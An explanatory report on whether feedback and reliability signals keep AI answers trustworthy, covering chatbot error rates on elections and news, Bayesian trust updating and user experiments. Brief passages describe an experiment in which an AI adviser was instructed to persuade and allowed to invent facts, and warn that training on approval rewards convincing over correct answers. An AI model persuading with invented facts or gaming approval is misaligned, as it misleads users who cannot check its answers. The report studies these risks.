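# Whether feedback and reliability ratings can keep AI-generated content trustworthy

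## What would it take for feedback to keep AI-generated content trustworthy?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the AI summaries that search engines now place above their lists of links, rely on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. These models get some answers wrong, and a wrong answer tends to read as smoothly as a right one. Readers who cannot check an answer rely on signals of reliability, such as how the system did last time, how other readers rated the answer, what score a rating company gives the website behind it, and where a claim came from. Developers use some of the same signals to change their systems. It is an open question how much any of this helps people match their trust to the accuracy of the text, and how much it makes the text more accurate.

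Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash about voting in Pennsylvania in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The chatbot gave election day as the deadline for requesting a mail-in ballot, but the real deadline was a week earlier, as the news agency AFP reported in *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Forum AI's researchers knew the right date. An ordinary voter who didn't might have pressed the thumbs-up button because the answer was clear and gave a date. Google would then have a record of a satisfied user, and nobody would link it to the voter's plan to request a ballot too late to use it.

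The thumbs-up is an approval signal, meaning a vote, rating or preference that records whether a reader liked an answer. It is evidence that the answer was correct only to the extent that the reader could tell. Ground-truth feedback is information, independent of the AI, about whether the answer was correct. In this case, that would be the state's election calendar, or a county office turning down the late request. The voter may well get that feedback eventually, but Google almost certainly won't.

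Researchers who study how people work with AI describe the voter's mistake as one of trust. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) defines trust calibration as adjusting one's trust to the true reliability of the system. Accepting an incorrect AI recommendation is overreliance, and not accepting a correct one is underreliance. Calibrated trust has to be specific to the kind of question being asked. A chatbot could be very good on where candidates stand and poor on filing deadlines, and a reader with one general level of trust would misjudge its reliability on both. Some overreliance also remains even when trust is calibrated. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right nine times in ten, and trusts it accordingly, will still accept the wrong answer unless something marks it out.

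Feedback can tell readers how far to trust an answer, and it can change the system that wrote the answer, but doing one does not ensure the other. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that after its reporters showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had failed, those questions stopped producing a summary. This changed the system but did not tell Bing's users how far to trust its other summaries. A published error rate, by contrast, can inform readers without changing the system.

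### The chain from error to repair

Feedback works only if five steps succeed in order. Someone has to notice that an answer is wrong and then report it. Whoever handles the report has to judge it correctly and trace the error to the system or source that caused it. The finding then has to reach later readers, or the developer has to use it to correct the system. If each step succeeded for four in five of the errors that reached it (an invented and generous figure), about a third of all errors would lead to a warning or a correction, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If any step failed completely, none would, however well the others worked.

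The hard part of reporting errors is noticing them, because people mostly ask questions whose answers they don't know. Some errors are obvious. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test run by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other errors are harder to spot. When asked in the same test why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have caused the confusion. Two astronauts had just spent nine months in orbit on a mission planned for eight days. A reader who half remembered the story could easily have decided they were mistaken.

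Polished answers may make this worse. An earlier Forum AI study, from May 2026, found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded those answers with its own AI model, so human graders need to check the finding before anyone relies on it heavily. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) also reports that 71% of the Americans who consulted a chatbot about the 2026 elections did so to check the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. These users would need another fact-checker to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

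Readers who notice an error still have to report it. The search company DuckDuckGo told NPR that it asks users to flag answers and fixes them continuously. Flagging works when the reader spots the error on the page, but it does little for the Pennsylvania voter, who finds out long after the conversation has ended.

Reports can also be wrong or disputable. Google objected that many of the answers NPR had marked as failures gave useful context and links. In the EBU and BBC test, the graders were professional journalists with written and video briefings, and the project teams still checked whether the evidence supported each serious problem they flagged and whether it was in the right category. Reports from anonymous readers who press a button don't get this review, and a wrong report that goes unchecked lowers trust in a correct answer.

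Feedback would also have to blame the right party. Asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact, named Radio France as the source, and linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of this material. A careful reader might mark down Gemini, Radio France or the Telegraph. A survey suggests that publishers do get part of the blame, as 42% of UK adults told the BBC that they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Feedback of that kind would lower a broadcaster's standing for a chatbot's mistake.

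The last step, getting the correction to people or into the system, can happen without help from readers. In late October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several AI tools about a fabricated allegation against a Texas Senate candidate. Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results), Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. When AFP tried again, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Google and Microsoft attributed the change to newer reporting on the web. Journalists' work had corrected the answers, but this did nothing for people who had asked earlier and received the false version.

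Professional testers can stand in for readers at the start of the chain, because they know the right answer before they ask. But they cover only the questions they choose, and feedback on all other questions depends on people like the voter in Pennsylvania. His thumbs-up for a wrong answer is worse than no feedback, because it counts in the answer's favour. A developer that trains on approval may end up rewarding answers for being convincing, whether or not they are correct.

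### How often the answers are wrong

In the oldest and most thorough of the recent tests, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They took the questions from what audiences search for and did not pick them to trip up the assistants. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Without seeing the assistants' names, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source didn't have). A problem counted as significant if it had a material effect on the answer; for accuracy, that meant an error that could materially mislead a reader.

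By that standard, the EBU and BBC found a significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, nearly all because of sourcing, but it did best on the specific question of how factually accurate an answer was. By the report's counts, 94 of Gemini's 675 answers (14%) had significant failures on that question, compared with 135 of 678 (20%) for ChatGPT.

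The broadcasters have a stake in the findings, because they want control over how AI companies use their content and are asking regulators to step in. Hiding the assistants' names protects the comparison between products from bias, but not the overall rate of problems. The systems tested are also out of date. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, which a version of GPT-5 had replaced as the free default by October 2025. In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, although the earlier round used paid versions of three of the four products.

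For a test in August 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard's researchers to write 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots caught that error, and on average they debunked the false premise about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, though still in a majority of cases. NPR also counted the answers that did nothing to challenge the falsehood, and compared them with ordinary searches in which the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. This comparison is useful because the realistic alternative to asking a chatbot is usually a search.

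NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites, so it has a commercial interest in public worry about bad sources. It helped write the questions and supplied the fact-checks, while NPR graded the answers. NewsGuard had earlier found that the ten largest AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, according to the technology site The Decoder. That figure still circulates, but it is out of date and can't be compared with NPR's result to show a trend, because an answer can fail to debunk a claim without repeating it.

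The third test concerns voting. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) announced interim results from a study that her organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, had commissioned from Dewey Digital. The firm collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races, and worded its questions using Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. These percentages are provisional, because the announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample or the method of grading, and leaves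 the full methodology to a final report.

The three tests found problems in 45%, about a quarter, and 5% of answers, but these figures can't be read as progress or as a ranking because the tests differed. The broadcasters asked everyday questions, NPR asked questions that contained a lie, and Dewey Digital asked what voters type into a search box. A missing source can make an answer fail the first test but doesn't affect a count of factual errors. Refusals also make the results harder to compare. The broadcasters left them out of their percentages, though only 0.5% of responses were refusals. In the voting study, refusals, errors or blanks made up 14% of answers to a set of English-language voting questions and 32% of answers to the Spanish versions. Results can also vary when the same product is asked the same question. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists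 several possible reasons, including the date, the user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversations, and updates to the system.

Forum AI's election study covered the same midterms as Gardner's and also counted answers with at least one factual error, but it found errors in almost 40% of answers, close to eight times her figure. The two organisations tested different sets of models with different questions, and Gardner may have excluded many errors by counting only "clear" ones. Neither number can be treated as the general error rate of AI on elections.

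The variation within each test is more informative, because a reader who learned only the average would trust some answers far too much and others too little. The EBU and BBC found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war. On voting questions, Gardner reports that Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three and ChatGPT in one in ten. Forum AI found that chatbots did worse on voting logistics than on candidates. Pew Research Center estimates that 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, and that four in ten of them asked how to register, where to vote or how to vote by mail.

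## How do people revise their trust after an AI is right or wrong?

Suppose the Pennsylvania voter had found out in time that the chatbot's deadline was wrong. He would then have to decide how much this one piece of ground-truth feedback should lower his trust in the chatbot's next answer. Abandoning the chatbot over one mistake would be an overreaction if it is usually right, but ignoring the mistake would waste the only evidence he has. Statistics has a standard method for calculating how much one outcome should change a belief, and researchers use it to judge whether people react too much or too little.

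### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when every answer is either right or wrong. Statisticians call this form Beta–Bernoulli updating:

expected accuracy = (S × prior + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

The prior is the accuracy a person expects before seeing any results, and S is the weight of that expectation, measured in answers. Someone with a prior of 70% and an S of 10 reasons as if they had already seen ten answers, seven right and three wrong. One more right answer raises their estimate to eight out of eleven, or 73%. One wrong answer instead lowers it to seven out of eleven, or 64%, and three wrong answers in a row lower it to seven out of thirteen, or 54%. The estimate changes faster when S is smaller. With an S of 2, a single wrong answer would lower it from 70% to 47%.

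With S at 10, the failure lowers the belief by about six points, while the success raises it by only three. The formula applies the same rule to both outcomes: the further the outcome is from what the person expected, the more the belief changes. For someone who expects 70% success, a failure is further from the expectation. If people expected the system to be right 30% of the time, a success would change their belief more. So a stronger reaction to an AI's mistakes than to its correct answers isn't enough to show bias. People should react that way whenever they expected the AI to be right more than half the time.

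The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the person learns for certain whether each answer was right. Chatbots fit these assumptions badly. Their accuracy varies with the kind of question, and developers keep updating them, which should make old evidence count for less. But in an experiment, the researcher can keep accuracy constant and tell participants whether each answer was right.

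### Belief reports after each answer

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, ran an experiment with 240 US adults. Each person spotted grammar errors, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, with ten items per task and the tasks in random order. For every item, they could answer themselves or use the AI's answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture questions. After each item, participants saw the correct answer next to the AI's, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next one right. This produced 7,200 ratings.

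The benchmark requires a value of S for each person. To find it, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong. Someone at 70% who expects to move to 73% after a right answer or 64% after a wrong one has an S of 10. When a participant's answers didn't make sense, the researchers assumed a value for S in some versions of the analysis.

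On average, people moved their reports in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes (0.47 to 0.52 of the distance, depending on the version of the analysis). The usual interpretation is that people under-react to evidence. But S came mostly from people's forecasts of how they would react, so they may instead have overstated how much one answer would sway them.

People's reported beliefs about the AI predicted whether they used its answers. The researchers estimated that a belief ten points higher raised the odds of using the AI's answer by somewhat less than a fifth. People who felt confident in their own ability used the AI less, even when they thought as well of it as others did.

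*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis the same researchers published in August 2026, found that 67.3% of the reports did not change after feedback and that 76.4% changed by less than five points. The researchers measured the slope of people's reported changes against the benchmark's changes, where a slope of 1 would mean that people moved as far as the formula prescribes. The slope was 0.494 overall but 0.949 among the reports that changed. This changes how the earlier result should be read, because the overall figure combined many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed by close to the prescribed amount.

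The 0.949 figure comes from cases selected by their outcome, so it can't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. If someone's reactions vary from no change after some answers to twice the prescribed change after others, dropping the cases with no change raises the average, whatever the person's typical reaction is. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat the figure as descriptive. It helps explain why the overall slope is so low, but it isn't an estimate of how fast people learn.

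A person's belief can also change without changing the rating they report. Suppose the person with a prior of 70% and an S of 10 rounds their ratings to the nearest ten. After one right answer their belief is 73%, which still rounds to 70, so they leave the slider alone. They move it to 80 only after a second or third right answer. People may also leave the slider alone because they are tired of rating the same thing, or because a small change doesn't seem worth reporting. The data can't separate these explanations from a real failure to learn.

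Participants whose reports never moved in 30 items stayed about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, although the feedback they saw was just as surprising as everyone else's. Those who changed their report at least once went from about 31 points away to 21. Someone with an S of 10 who followed the formula would have halved the gap, to about 15. Participants had seen the correct answer ten times in a row on one kind of question, far more feedback than most chatbot users get.

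### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

An AI may also state how confident it is in each answer, and people can learn how far to trust that stated confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people and an AI whose stated confidence was misleading. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's guess about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that guess, and then judged whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out immediately after each judgment whether they were correct.

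Li and Steyvers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the AI. This table gives the share of correct judgments in the first and last ten trials.

| The AI's stated confidence | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, a large fall in overreliance for an experiment with a median length of nine minutes. The reversed AI was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

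Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence, c, into the accuracy they expect, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is the weight the person gives to the AI's stated confidence. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the stated confidence as it is, and one with a negative w trusts the AI less when it claims to be more confident. After each trial, b and w shift in proportion to the gap between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and v. In the overconfident group, the estimated b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. When the AI claimed to be 50% sure, these people at first expected it to be right 65% of the time, but by the end only 13%.

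The task made this learning about as easy as possible. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly. Feedback was also immediate, and Li and Steyvers expect people to find the learning harder when feedback is delayed or absent. Real products usually show a confidence label without revealing the correct answer soon afterward. The experiment shows that people can learn to reinterpret a misleading signal, but not whether they get enough feedback to do so in ordinary use.

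### Do failures weigh more than successes?

The belief that people are unforgiving towards machines comes in large part from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported five experiments with statistical forecasting models, years before chatbots were in common use. In one experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, while others saw the results of their own forecasts, of both, or of neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

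Across experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. The team concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Losing some confidence may have been reasonable, since anyone who expected near-perfect forecasts should have lowered their estimate after seeing several misses. The mistake was switching to a forecaster with a worse record. The experiments therefore show a double standard between machines and people, but not that people give failures more weight than the benchmark allows. The double standard isn't universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two results may be compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues found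 the aversion in people who had watched the algorithm make errors.

People reacted more mildly to errors in a recent experiment with generative AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The researchers arranged for one, three or five of the attempts to fail. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

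These bids can be compared with the benchmark. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the best bid is 50 cents multiplied by the tool's expected accuracy. A person who expected the tool to match its track record would bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, a gap of 20 cents between the best and worst records. For a person with an S of 10, the gap would be 10 cents. The actual gap was 6 cents, so people responded to the errors less than the formula would suggest. This comparison is rough, because dislike of gambling lowers bids, and participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their prompts as much as the tool. The experiment also didn't offer a human alternative, so it doesn't contradict Dietvorst and colleagues.

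The belief reports of Biswas and colleagues allow a more direct test because they let us compare successes and failures that were equally surprising. When surprise was equal, the odds that a report moved were about 12% lower after a correct AI answer than after a wrong one. They say that people may be more sensitive to failures, but that the difference could also come from rounding or from high beliefs having little room to rise. They also fitted a model that lets good and bad news carry different weights, in either direction, and it best described 26% of the sequences of reports. This is weak evidence because, in simulated data where this model was the true one, the method identified it only 40% of the time.

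Li and Steyvers found that trust can change faster after either wrong or right answers, depending on the AI. With the overconfident AI, people's baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers than after right ones (estimated learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after right answers (0.51, against 0.14 after wrong ones). People seem to have learned most from the outcomes that exposed the AI's bias, which were confident mistakes in one group and hesitant successes in the other. Together with the bids, these results make it hard to defend a general rule that AI failures outweigh successes, at least when people see every outcome. People have good reason to react more strongly to failures when they expect a system to be mostly right, and there is little firm evidence that they react much more strongly than that expectation justifies.

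People revise their trust differently when an AI succeeds by catching someone else's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people choose courses in a simulated meeting with a university adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser at first failed to notice that a chosen course was invalid. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, called in an AI assistant that found it, or worked alongside an AI that flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

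The adviser's mistake lowered trust even though it did no lasting harm. Without AI, trust in the adviser was 85 on a scale of 1 to 100 when the adviser made no mistake and 64 when the adviser made one. When the adviser called in the AI, the scores were 83 and 67. The average loss of trust was therefore smaller with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a study of this size could easily miss a small effect. Trust in the AI assistant did not differ significantly between people who had seen it correct an error and people who had not.

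One explanation is that participants gave the human both the blame and the responsibility. Another, based on the benchmark, is that trust rose far too little for a questionnaire to detect. If people already expected a program that checks course rules to be right 95% of the time, one more success would raise that expectation only to 95.5% with an S of 10. The AI in this study was always right, so Kim and colleagues could not measure how much trust it would have lost by failing.

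A later experiment on experts with AI support, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), found a similar pattern. When a technician failed, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI did not change significantly. The study cautions that a significant effect on one target and a non-significant effect on another do not show that the two effects differ. The researchers did not test that difference. The same caution applies to Kim and colleagues' result.

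### From one task to the next

Because one chatbot answers every kind of question, an error or success on one topic can change trust on another. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. If a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next task was three to four points higher. For example, if one person finished the picture questions believing the AI was 85% accurate and another believed it was 55% accurate, their estimates would be about 9 to 13 points apart at the start of the grammar task, although the AI was 30% accurate on that task for both.

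Biswas and colleagues treat resetting trust completely for a new task as the rational response, which is too strict as a general rule. A system's abilities on different tasks are often related, so a person who knows nothing else about the new task could reasonably use performance on the old one as a guide. In this experiment that guide was misleading, because doing well on pictures went with doing badly on grammar. Part of the carry-over may also reflect stable differences between people. Participants who generally trusted automation began every task with higher expectations, and the statistical model only partly separates this lasting optimism from the effect of the previous task.

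An AI's success can mislead people in the same way. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a fallacy of composition, in which people take an AI's strong performance on a narrow task as proof of broad competence. A voter might check what a chatbot says about a candidate he knows well, find it correct, and then believe what it says about the mail-in ballot deadline. Voting logistics was the weaker topic in Forum AI's study, so he would be trusting the chatbot more where it was more likely to be wrong.

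Distrust of one system can spread to others. Richardson and colleagues found that after one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms, according to a summary by Biswas and colleagues.

Trust might also depend on which questions an AI gets wrong. A person who fails an easy question will probably fail harder ones too, but AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complex ones. Participants bid an average of 23 cents to use the AI after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, which was not a significant difference. On a questionnaire, however, easy errors lowered participants' expectations of how useful AI would be more than hard errors did. In earlier work that Anthis and colleagues cite, Raux and Dreyfuss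 found that people gave lower estimates of accuracy after an error on an easy task. Errors on easy questions may therefore hurt an AI's reputation more than they change what people will pay to use it.

### Winning trust back

Correct answers rebuild trust slowly, even for someone who follows the formula exactly. The person whose estimate fell from 70% to 64% after one failure needs three correct answers to get back above 70%. In general, if a person started out expecting accuracy p, it takes p / (1 − p) successes to offset each failure, which is 2.3 at 70% and 19 at 95%. So people who are slow to return to a highly trusted system after a mistake may be responding correctly to the evidence.

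Designers have looked for quicker ways to restore trust, mostly in research on robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations found mixed results. In an experiment where a robot failed repeatedly, none of the four restored trust to its earlier level, although the next failure may have come too soon for trust to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures repeat, and that trust drops more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

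When a robot keeps failing, what it says stops restoring trust, which is good for calibration. An apology doesn't make the next answer more accurate, so if it restores trust by itself, it moves people's trust away from the system's real reliability. Explanations that shift the blame raise the same concern. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation task in which the explanation that repaired trust best attributed the failure to outside factors. If the robot was actually at fault, that explanation would mislead people. *WSM-Aware HRI* summarises other experiments in which an apology that accepted fault worked better than a denial, so honesty need not reduce trust more than evasion does.

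The evidence on chatbots is thinner. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathetic and explanatory apologies from chatbots and found that people broadly preferred explanatory ones, but disagreed about which kind suited a hallucination, a statement the AI has made up. The study measured which apologies people liked, not whether their later trust matched the chatbot's accuracy, and it had no version without an apology. An explanation could help with this match if it told users which other answers to doubt, such as those based on last year's election calendar. But the chatbot would have to be right about the cause of its mistake, and the user would have to notice the mistake first, as the user in the study's script always did.

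## What happens when readers cannot tell that an answer is wrong?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers told participants whether the AI had been right, but chatbot users rarely get this feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much the feedback matters. They gave participants an AI adviser that was right every time, half the time or never, and showed the correct answers to only some of them.

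### An adviser with a bad record

Participants in all four experiments first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Every question had two possible answers, and people in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

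Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the adviser in a chat window and answered each one again after discussing it. The adviser established its track record in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched sides. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable test after seeing the results.

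In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates talked to an AI adviser, OpenAI's since-withdrawn GPT-4.5, and saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the final conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of its students, and the one with a mixed record persuaded 80%. The adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 61%, although students rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. Only the difference between the best and worst records was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched anyway, because the final question was one they had been unsure about. Four proven mistakes in a row had therefore reduced the adviser's influence considerably but not eliminated it.

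Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave them no feedback. The three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students. A bad record didn't lower these figures, though there was plenty of room for it to do so. The figures were already so high that a good record could have raised them only slightly.

Experiment 3 compared the two conditions directly by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder. The final question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. About half of the students got a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons, instead of a conversation. This table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

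| Form of advice | Feedback? | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The best-known figures in the paper's abstract come from the two conversation rows, though the abstract presents them as findings from all four experiments. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser did ten points better than the always-right one, but each group had only about 50 people and the gap could easily be due to chance. More importantly, these students showed no sign of trusting the bad adviser less.

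Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it more than they gain it. That fits most of their data, but feedback also seems to have built trust. In the table, students followed the good adviser more often when they had seen proof that it was right (67%, against 38% without feedback).

Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall and hints persuaded 17%, so most of the adviser's influence came from its arguments. The adviser's record made a similar difference to both, at least on the measure chosen in advance. People may simply learn whether an adviser's choice is a good clue to the right answer, which wouldn't require a conversation.

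In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Across all five conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. A perfect record helped the AI more than it helped the human advisers. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record, while the human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference. These human advisers were ordinary participants defending whichever answer the researchers gave them. Even when that answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would fare against a human expert.

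The researchers instructed the AI to persuade and allowed it to invent facts. A chatbot that is wrong by accident might argue less forcefully, or back down when the user objects. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The first three experiments used students at a single American university, and the fourth gave every group feedback, so the central finding about missing feedback comes only from students. That finding held even when students were confident of the right answer, as they were on the questions in Experiment 3.

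### Why four mistakes went unpunished

Someone who gets no feedback can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. The design of these experiments made that comparison useless, because every student had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right adviser and the always-wrong adviser therefore each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice.

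The same thing happens outside the laboratory whenever a reader is guessing. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability p, the reader is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

On two-choice questions, a reader who is right half the time will agree with the AI half the time, however accurate it is, so the reader can't use agreement to judge the AI. A reader who is right 90% of the time would agree with a perfect AI on 90% of questions and with one that guesses at random on 50%, a difference they could notice. Earlier experiments cited by Jones and colleagues also found that people can sometimes judge human advisers without feedback. The new results may therefore understate how well people can judge an AI on familiar topics. They apply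 better when people ask a chatbot about something they don't know, which is the usual reason for asking.

Students in Experiment 3 did sense some of the errors. In the first four conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with them, students gave in 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But the students who had heard four wrong arguments were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. The researchers suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, noticing an error isn't enough to calibrate trust, because the reader also has to treat it as evidence that the system is unreliable.

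In Experiment 2, following the always-wrong adviser may have been partly reasonable. Students rated it as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right adviser (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they were close to guessing on the final question, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser they think is right more than half the time. This reasoning doesn't apply to Experiment 3, where students gave up answers they had been almost certain of.

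### When the truth arrives

Economists studied this problem long before chatbots. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality they discover in use. A shopper can try on a coat in the shop but has to cut open a melon at home. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Repairs are their typical example. The owner of a repaired engine can tell that it runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or only a small adjustment.

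AI answers can be experience goods or credence goods, depending on what the user learns after acting on them. Jones and colleagues distinguish feedback that comes late, feedback that has several possible causes, and feedback that never comes. Cases in which the user promptly learns whether the answer was right form a fourth group.

| When the truth arrives | Example | What the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
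| Promptly | A program that should sort a list | It fails within seconds |
| Late | Advice on retirement savings | The plan falls short years later, when the system that gave the advice no longer exists |
| Ambiguously | A cover letter for a job application | No interview, which may be due to the letter, the applicant or the competition |
| Never | An account of why a war began | Nothing, unless the user looks elsewhere |

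One answer can belong to several groups. A program that sorts the list correctly may also contain a security flaw, which the user discovers a year later or not at all. Seeing the program work could raise the user's trust in code they have no way to judge. The wrong ballot deadline belongs with the errors that users discover late, though a Pennsylvania voter who changes his mind and never requests a ballot won't discover it at all.

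Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a garage whose customer cannot see the repair and pays only if the car runs afterwards. The garage has to fix the car, but it can do a small repair and charge for a large one. The threat of not being paid controls only the part of the service that the customer can observe. By the same reasoning, an AI developer is much more likely to lose customers over code that crashes than over a wrong date in a history answer that nobody checks. Unlike the garage's cheating, an AI's error may profit nobody, but in both cases the customer's satisfaction is poor evidence about the hidden part.

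Readers can find some errors by checking, but comparing an AI summary with the 80-page report behind it uses up the time the summary was meant to save. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an analysis of users' own accounts of how they handle AI errors, 11% of participants said they don't verify answers at all. Others check only when an answer seems wrong or unclear. This saves effort, but they miss every error that looks right, and they learn how reliable the suspicious answers are but little about the rest. One participant had a better rule, and was more likely to check when a mistake would do more damage and when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge.

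### How well readers spot wrong answers

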